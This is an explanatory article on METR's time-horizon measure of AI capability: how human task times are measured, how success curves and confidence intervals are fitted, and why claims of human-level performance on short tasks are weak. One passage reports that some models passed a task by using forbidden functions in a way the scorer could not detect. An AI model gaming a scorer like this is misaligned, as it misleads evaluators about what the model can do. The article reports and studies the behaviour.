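# How long a task can AI models do? Measuring time horizons and testing claims of human-level performance on short tasks

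## What is a time horizon, and what does "human-level on short tasks" mean?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the working time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in March 2025 and has applied it to new models since. The models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code, and the tasks come mostly from software work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes abilities that were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

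People who cite time horizons often also make the stronger claim that AI models have already reached human level on short tasks, which take a person seconds or minutes. People mean at least three different things by this, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Human time and the success curve

The measure starts from human time, which is how long a person with the relevant skills needs to complete a task. For most tasks, METR pays such people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the task and times them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, gives examples. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program for testing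 trading strategies so that it runs up to thirty times faster takes eight hours.

A set of separate short tasks does not count as one long task. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

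A model attempts these tasks through a scaffold, which is software that gives it the instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. A scorer, which in METR's original suite is always a piece of code, decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR lets the agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the outcomes. This success curve gives the model's estimated chance of success for every human time, and it falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

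Suppose an office tests a new assistant on a few hundred jobs and knows how long each takes an experienced secretary. Looking up a train time takes the secretary two minutes, and the assistant almost never gets it wrong. Booking a room and inviting the guests takes the secretary 25 minutes, and the assistant succeeds at jobs of that length 80% of the time. Planning a visitor's two-day programme takes the secretary two hours, and the assistant succeeds at jobs of that length about half the time. This assistant has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

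A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks can be much more likely to succeed on some of them than on others. METR found this with GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks with a human time between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a second try often won't fix a failure. Success may vary in the same way among five-minute tasks.

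### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review observed that readers often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, though some readers think it means the model works on its own for two hours. Whether the office assistant plans the visitor's programme in ten minutes or a week, the horizon is still two hours. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look fewer things up.

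A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. Even on METR's own tasks, it fails half the time at that length. According to a January note by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026), some jobs are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note applying the method to other domains, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. The same note puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world. Horizons can also be very long in a narrow domain. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a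 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites a calculation that the chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days on chess alone. The conversion from chess strength to time is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, but whatever the exact figure, a horizon on chess is a poor guide to performance on other work.

A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are skilled but new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer starting a contract. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a handful of real jobs from METR's own code. One job was to write simple comments across ten files. The people who maintained the code needed less than five minutes, and a baseliner needed 93. Three models from 2024 failed the job in all 30 attempts. That is a terrible result on a short task if the maintainers' time sets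 the length, but an unsurprising one if the task is counted as the hour and a half it took the baseliner.

Epoch AI illustrates the same gap with email. Most emails take well under an hour to write and models write fluent ones in seconds, yet people still write their own. A model that drafts a reply to a job enquiry usually does not know whether the recipient wants the job, what is on their calendar or what the two people said to each other last week. Writing the reply is a short task, but it may draw on knowledge that took months to gather, and a test task that comes with everything the agent needs leaves out the work of gathering it.

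### Why METR proposed the measure

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* announced the time horizon measure in early 2025. It described AI systems that outperformed experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks researchers use to compare models, did little to explain this apparent contradiction.

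Kwa and colleagues had three complaints about benchmarks. Many consist of artificial puzzles with no economic value. Many contain only questions that the models of the day got wrong, because the benchmarks' makers removed the rest, and this biases comparisons with people. And models soon solve nearly all of each benchmark (saturation), after which its scores no longer distinguish the strong models. Researchers then move to a harder test whose scores have no fixed relation to the old ones, so comparing a percentage on a 2019 test with one on a 2025 test doesn't show how much models improved in between.

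Human time gives such tests a common scale, which let Kwa and colleagues compare GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 seconds, with the best models of 2025. The first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and the revision added OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Human time also matters outside the test, since employers pay for it. METR also chose length because agents seemed to lack the ability to string many steps together more often than they lacked the skill for single steps. If that is right, a model can do very well on exams, which consist of short questions, and still be a poor assistant.

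The scale has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Human time predicts models' average success well overall, and Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation. The relation is much weaker for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, which most talk of "short tasks" is about, human time is also a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for a model.

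### Where the human-level claim comes from

METR's paper credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of grading AI by the time people need for a task. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who get time t for the task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI would also have to beat them at answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts and blurring an image in Photoshop. A 1-hour AGI would also have to beat them at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions.

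Ngo's definition limits how long the human gets but not how long the machine takes. He compares machines with experts because most people have so little practice at most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He judged that the systems of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This forecast is much stronger than his definition, which requires beating only most experts on most tasks, and a single such ten-minute task at which people still did better would have refuted it.

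When Ngo published this definition, a commenter objected that the physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time, but only after decades of thinking about the subject, so it was unclear whether these were one-second tasks. Ngo replied that questions about whatever a particular expert has been studying make an unfair comparison, and that doing a month of new research is a one-month task. This rule is sensible, but whoever picks the questions still has to decide which ones are unfair, and much expert work consists of quick judgements that rest on long familiarity with one patient, one firm or one body of code.

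The claim's other source was METR's announcement, which stated that current models had an "almost 100% success rate" on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than around 4 hours. A footnote likened METR's approach to Ngo's, and readers understandably merged the two into a claim that AI had reached expert level on anything that takes a few minutes. METR had not said so. Its figure is the models' pass rate on METR's own tasks, and does not compare them with experts. The figure also depends heavily on very short items. The original suite included 66 single-step questions that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password, but few tasks between those and the longer ones, most of which started at about 4 minutes.

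### Three claims under one name

The phrase "human-level on short tasks" can stand for any of these:

1. The model nearly always passes tasks that take experts minutes.
2. The model does such tasks at least as well as experts who get the same time.
3. The model does so across most kinds of short task.

METR's 2025 statement is a version of the first claim. Ngo's t-AGI is a slightly stronger version of the third, since his system has to beat the experts rather than equal them.

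To test the first claim, researchers need to know how long the tasks take humans, but they don't need humans to compete with the model. They also need a large and varied set of short tasks, because it is hard to show from a few dozen that a model "nearly always" succeeds. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

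A high pass rate can also overstate a model's ability because of contamination or cheating. Contamination means that test tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should work out. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Cheating means passing the scorer's check without doing the task as intended. In one of METR's eight-hour tasks, for example, the agent had to build a language model without certain standard programming functions, but some models used the forbidden functions indirectly, in a way the scorer could not detect. METR now searches the agents' attempts for such tricks, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones before the results count.

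Testing whether a model is human-level on short tasks requires having people and models do the same tasks under the same conditions and counting the failures of both. The model's pass rate alone is not enough, because a model that passes 97% of five-minute tasks is worse than experts who pass 99.9% of them but better than experts who pass 90%. A pass also doesn't show whose work was better, because the scorer only checks whether an attempt meets a set standard.

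METR collected its human data to estimate how long tasks take people, and it calculated those times from successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues once calculated a time horizon for the baseliners as if they were a model, and got about 90 minutes. That is less than o3's 110 minutes, but they warn against comparing the two. METR's payment scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more, so many of the human failures are weak evidence of what people can do.

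Evidence for the third claim would have to come from a fair sample of the short cognitive tasks that people do, including those that involve looking at a screen, dealing with other people or knowing the history of a project. METR's original suite contains no task that requires a mouse or involves another person. It also has no judgment tasks, which a person has to assess because no program can check the quality of the result quickly and clearly. The update of November 2026 added some. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading and scoring an argument may well be a short task, although designing an evaluation hardly is.

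## How do researchers establish how long a task takes a person?

A model's time horizon is expressed in terms of how long tasks take people, so any error in the human times carries over directly into the horizon. METR's first suite combined three sets of tasks, and METR determined the human times differently for each.

### The three task sets

More than half the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Most are technical, but some test general reasoning. Each has instructions, from a sentence to a few paragraphs long, and usually some starting code or data. METR wanted realistic tasks that people with a few years' experience could mostly solve, rather than the hardest tasks it could find.

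Even the shortest HCAST tasks take a person about a minute, which is far too long for a model like GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues therefore added the short single-step questions, which they call SWAA (software atomic actions). They wrote 71 questions without trying any model on them, so that they could not favour ones that models found easy or hard, and then dropped five that more than one person got wrong. The long tasks in the suite include RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research that earlier work used to compare agents with human experts.

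| Task set | Tasks in TH1 (2025) | Tasks in TH1.1 (2026) | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Decide which team in a company should look into an alert |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data files to another format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose internal representations of words someone has shuffled |

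METR released the larger suite, TH1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 other tasks, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. METR usually removed or revised a task because its instructions were confusing, its scorer was faulty or agents could too easily cheat on it. METR changed the human time for 26 of the revised tasks.

### Timing the baseliners

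The baseliners for HCAST have about five years' experience in their field on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions, tools and computer environment as the agents, but they are not allowed to use AI. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. Baseliners earn one bonus for succeeding and another for beating everyone else's time, so they have a reason to work quickly. An attempt succeeds if it reaches a target score, and the same target applies to the agents.

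Kwa and colleagues had about 460 human attempts at their 97 HCAST tasks, and 286 of the attempts succeeded. METR combines the times of the successful attempts at each task by taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. One baseliner often takes two or three times as long as another, and a very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does.

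Suppose four people try to repair a faulty program. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after three hours. METR ignores the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The repair therefore counts as a one-hour task. An ordinary average would be 70 minutes. Over the whole suite, ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer, according to METR's January note.

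When a task has no successful attempt, either because everyone who tried failed or because nobody tried, a researcher estimates the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate is based on similar tasks that baseliners completed, or on quality checks in which someone did the task under looser conditions. In the 2025 paper, 21 of 169 human times were estimates. Estimates are far more common among long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 of eight hours or more.

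This procedure cannot time a two-second question, because it adds seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead. For SWAA, METR staff answered the questions in a web app. The clock started once they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. Three or four people answered each question.

For RE-Bench, the task length is a time limit rather than a measured completion time. Participants had eight hours to score as high as possible, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for between seven and nine hours. Participants were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

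### How far off a human time can be

In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much its results depend on choices like these. METR estimated the error in a single person's time from tasks that several people had completed, and the error in researchers' estimates from tasks that had both an estimate and measured times. About 80% of single attempts came within a factor of three of a task's true length, meaning the average time that a large number of baseliners would take. About 80% of the estimates came within a factor of four. So if a researcher estimates that a task takes eight hours, there is roughly a one in five chance that its true length is under two hours or over 32.

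Averaging the times from four successful attempts reduces a typical error from a factor of three to about 1.7, provided the errors are independent. But if all the baseliners are slow because none of them has seen the code before, the average will be too long no matter how many people METR times.

Random errors also tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task can have a very long recorded time because it really takes that long, or because the person who did it was slow or the estimate was too high. This inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks.

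METR tried two ways of correcting for this. First, it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. Second, it added random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate them with no errors. This suggested that the best models' horizons were about 30% too high, although METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% correction would lower the horizon it had reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the top-scoring model, from 12 hours to between eight and nine. The 80% horizons, however, were probably about 20% too low.

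On short tasks, much of the measured time can be overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work. This may partly explain why Fithian found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. SWAA times leave out most of this overhead, so a minute on the shortest HCAST tasks is not quite equivalent to a minute of SWAA questions.

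### Which way the biases push

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If METR had counted the three hours spent by the person who gave up on the faulty program as a finishing time, the task's length would have been 79 minutes instead of 60. Even 79 minutes would be too low, because the program was still broken after three hours. The bias is largest on long tasks, where baseliners often failed more than half the time. It makes models look less capable, because a model that completes such a task is credited with fewer hours than it should be.

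Kwa and colleagues left failures out anyway, because using them properly would have taken many more attempts at every task, and because people often seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise. If the person in the example stopped because the work was dull, those three hours don't show that the task is long.

By contrast, using people who don't know the code makes tasks look longer. The best evidence comes from the 2025 paper, which compared baseliners with the maintainers of METR's own code on four jobs and found the baseliners 5 to 18 times slower. The low end comes from a job that took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113 minutes, and the baseliner's work still needed changes. On the other three jobs, where the baseliner's work was good enough to use, the baseliner was 14 to 19 times slower.

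In one of those three jobs, a program kept crashing because it tried to save a chart in a folder that did not exist. The maintainer fixed it in five minutes and the baseliner in 81. Baseliners on these jobs often didn't know the tools the code relied on, or had to remind themselves of a statistical method. Since a newcomer has to learn such things only once, the gap would probably be smaller on a job that took several days. It should also be smaller on METR's test tasks, which need less background than real jobs do. METR still thinks its human times are probably too long for someone doing equivalent work in their usual job.

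The models did about as well on the maintainers' jobs as the baseliners' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average programmer, which has the opposite effect of shortening the human times somewhat. METR says in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

If METR tends to give its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, its time estimates for long tasks will be too low relative to those for short tasks. This will make the best models' horizons look too short and the growth in horizons look slower than it was.

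How much errors in the human times matter depends on whether one wants to know a model's horizon or how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Random uncertainty widened the error ranges around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The largest effect came from assuming that all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported two hours could be 52 minutes or about four and a half hours.

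The doubling time, which is how long it takes the best available horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two horizons is unchanged. An error that affects only tasks of certain lengths doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had done the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. METR's January note raises a similar concern about the long tasks, most of which have only estimated times. If those estimates are all too high or all too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

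### What horizon would people score?

The baseliners' own time horizon was about 90 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had expected eight hours, because METR would pay for up to eight hours' work on a task.

A two-hour task is one that took the successful baseliners about two hours. Many people who tried tasks of that length failed, so a model that succeeds on half of them is being compared with people who also fail some. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is an average human score, so many of the experts must score below it. Even on SWAA, where the questions take seconds, METR's own staff failed 13 of 249 attempts.

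*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the baseliners' actual success rate instead of a fixed 50%. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is still more reliable than the baseliners, which is where their success curves cross. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that models will reach human level on METR's kind of task in about 2026 or 2027.

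Many of the baseliners' failures reflect METR's payment scheme rather than their ability. If two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one can move their crossing point a long way. In a discussion of another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the proposal's author agreed that the horizons were quite sensitive to the human data and that METR needed better data, but assuming stronger human performance had moved the predicted date only from early to late 2026. The right human success rate to compare models with is somewhere between the baseliners' rate and 100%, but it can't be determined from METR's data.

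### Is the sample good enough?

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too weak to support the conclusions people draw from them. He calculated that METR had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many of them by the same people, whom METR had found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He wrote that three people from one social network cannot show how long a task takes software engineers in general. He also thought it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take, since slower people earn more.

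The pay also rewarded speed. By Witkin's own account, baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. The bonus for succeeding was half their hourly rate multiplied by the average number of hours the task took, and the bonus for the fastest success was the full rate multiplied by the same number. On a task that takes two hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn $80 by taking an extra hour, but $160 for being the fastest. Someone with no hope of being fastest would gain by going slowly, but Kwa and colleagues also saw baseliners gain by giving up early. It is hard to say whether the incentives made the times longer or shorter overall.

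Witkin is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative. But drawing on METR's contacts, if it had any effect, probably made the models look worse. The group was largely made up of graduates of top universities, who are likely to be faster than programmers in general, and shorter human times give the models shorter horizons.

METR's January note does not mention Witkin, but it answers much of his case. METR accepts that most tasks have few baselines and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than 25%. It says it did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result because both the tasks and the baseliners were very expensive. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, had made the same point in a comment on abstractapplic's 2025 post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, adding that METR had already spent more than $150,000.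 METR's main defence is that it cared most about the growth rate. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler's results support this for every error that could be tested with the available data.

METR has also found similar growth on other benchmarks. Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer, the publication that ran his essay, that this is weak confirmation because the human times for many of those benchmarks are annotators' guesses. The 2025 paper includes some support for his objection in its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in widely used software. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need. METR's baseliners took much longer than the estimates on the easiest tasks, while the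 mismatch was smaller on harder ones. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, about half the 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates partly explain the difference.

Inaccurate human completion times can distort even a growth rate if the errors depend on task length. They affect claims about short tasks more, because those claims depend on the times themselves. An error of a factor of three is small on a scale from one second to 30 hours, but it can make a ten-minute task look like a half-hour one.

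## How is a horizon calculated from successes and failures?

To fit a model's success curve, METR runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and records how often it passes. METR chooses the curve's general shape in advance and uses the results only to estimate where the curve lies and how steeply it falls.

### The formula

METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often fit to yes-or-no outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

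logit p = a − b log₂(t)

Here, t is the time a task takes a human, in minutes, and p is the model's chance of passing a task of that length. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A 50% chance gives even odds and a logit of 0, while an 80% chance gives odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39. Since log₂(t) rises by one whenever t doubles, b is the amount the logit falls with each doubling of task length. The constant a is the logit for a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero.

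Some algebra turns this into a version that contains the horizon itself:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, in minutes like t. On a task as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is one half. The exponent k, which equals b divided by ln 2 (about 0.69), sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With a high k, the model passes nearly everything shorter than its horizon and fails nearly everything longer. The pass rate declines more gradually when k is low, so the model fails some very short tasks and passes some very long ones.

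Once METR has h and k, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/k). For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is h × 0.25^(1/k).

Exam researchers use similar formulas, but they estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can calculate each model's horizon without using other models' results.

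### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. When METR (2026) introduced the TH1.1 suite, it listed the model's 50% horizon on the old suite as 289 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. At 27 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

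(27/289)^k = 1/4

k = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58

That makes b about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. For a four-minute task, t/h is 4/289, or about 0.014. Raised to the power k this becomes 0.082, so p is 1/1.082, or about 92%. The same calculation gives these values for other lengths:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
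| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

On this curve, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours still fails about 4% of one-minute tasks. Its 98% horizon is about 22 seconds, and METR thinks some jobs are only worth handing over to a model at 98% reliability.

The percentages for short tasks, such as Opus 4.5's 92% on four-minute tasks, are extrapolated from a fitted curve rather than observed. The 92% is calculated from two published numbers and an assumption about the curve's shape, and a modest change in one of those numbers can alter it a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that quotes METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. These figures come from the newer suite and include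 a correction that METR made in March. They give a k of 0.77, a success rate of 97% on four-minute tasks and a 99% horizon of about 45 seconds. The 50% horizon hardly changed, but the 99% horizon became about seven times longer.

The real pass rates also don't seem to follow a smooth curve at the short end. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the SWAA questions, which take people seconds, and the HCAST tasks, which take a minute or more, and a logistic curve can't reproduce that jump.

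### Fitting and weighting

METR finds h and k by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. This method is very sensitive to unexpected results. A failure on a task where the curve gives the model a 99.9% chance of success counts against that curve about ten times as much as a failure where it gives a 50% chance.

The fit uses only passes and failures, even on tasks that are scored with partial marks. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial marks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from under an hour to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated what recent models could do, because on most tasks it is easier to get half marks on average than to match the human standard half the time.

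Tasks also differ in how much they count. METR groups similar tasks into families, such as creating crosswords of different sizes. TH1.1 has about 80 families, with between one and 20 tasks in each. A model that can make a 3×3 crossword can probably make a slightly larger one, so ten crossword tasks provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as the single task, not 16 times. In its March analysis of modelling choices, METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

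### Confidence intervals

METR uses a method called the bootstrap to calculate the 95% confidence interval it publishes with each horizon. The method treats the existing tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks METR might have used. A computer picks task families at random from METR's list until it has as many as the original suite, and it may pick some families several times and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks inside each family and with the attempts at each task. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

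For Opus 4.5 on the old suite, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from just under 2 hours to about 21 hours. Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks, and much less from luck in individual attempts. When METR reran the old tasks on different evaluation software, the model's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270. Some models' horizons changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, which was still well inside its interval.

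The intervals do not account for errors in the human times or for a badly chosen curve. But they can make comparisons between models look less certain than they are, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to pick tasks that were easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap widely even when one model clearly did better.

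### Why the strongest models are hard to place

In April, METR's page of measurements showed an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't do to set lower and upper limits on its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which gave METR good evidence that the model's horizon was at least several hours but little evidence of its upper limit. Scores on an ordinary saturated benchmark bunch together just below the maximum, but time horizon estimates spread out because a time horizon has no maximum.

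Under this formula, little evidence separates a long horizon from an extremely long one. Metavert gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A curve through those two points predicts that the model will pass 56% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with the same 80% horizon but a 50% horizon of 60 hours predicts 67%. That difference amounts to three or four of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer. The curves differ more on 30-hour tasks, where they predict 37% and 56%, but only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

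In the bootstrap, some random selections leave out several of the long tasks that the model failed, which makes the fitted horizon much higher. Others repeat those tasks and give a much lower figure. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, as he remembered it, to something like eight or 20 hours.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the confidence interval around a model's horizon. When METR expanded its suite from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. Tasks that a model has already mastered do much less to limit the upper end, however many there are.

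### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had been using regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values so that a fit doesn't follow random noise too closely. The penalty was the square of the slope, which made the curves flatter than the results justified.

Flattening the curves made 50% horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. The results constrain a curve most where there are many tasks, so a flatter curve tilts around that region. Most tasks in the suite are much shorter than the horizon of a strong model like Opus 4.6, so its curve tilted around a point where the model usually succeeds and fell to 50% at a longer task length. Weak models fail most of the suite, so their curves tilted around a point below 50% and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake also made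 80% horizons too short for models in general.

METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Older language models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more. The penalty is still in METR's code, but its relative weight is now too small to have a practical effect.

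### Other curves and a shared slope

The same March analysis tested whether the logistic curve was a good choice. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Because the fit is very sensitive to unexpected results, a few such failures flatten the entire curve, which can lengthen the 50% horizon.

METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, which is odd for a measure of ability. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite.

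METR tried 11 alternative methods. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, since research on human reliability suggests that people get even trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another used a curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more gradually. Several used no formula and instead averaged or smoothed the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Compared with the standard method, they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's usual figures may therefore make recent models look somewhat too good at long tasks and too unreliable at shorter ones.

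The most successful alternative, and one of the simplest, keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same slope, so models differ only in their horizons. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the most accurate predictions on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared slope did better than METR's standard method on 11 of them. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

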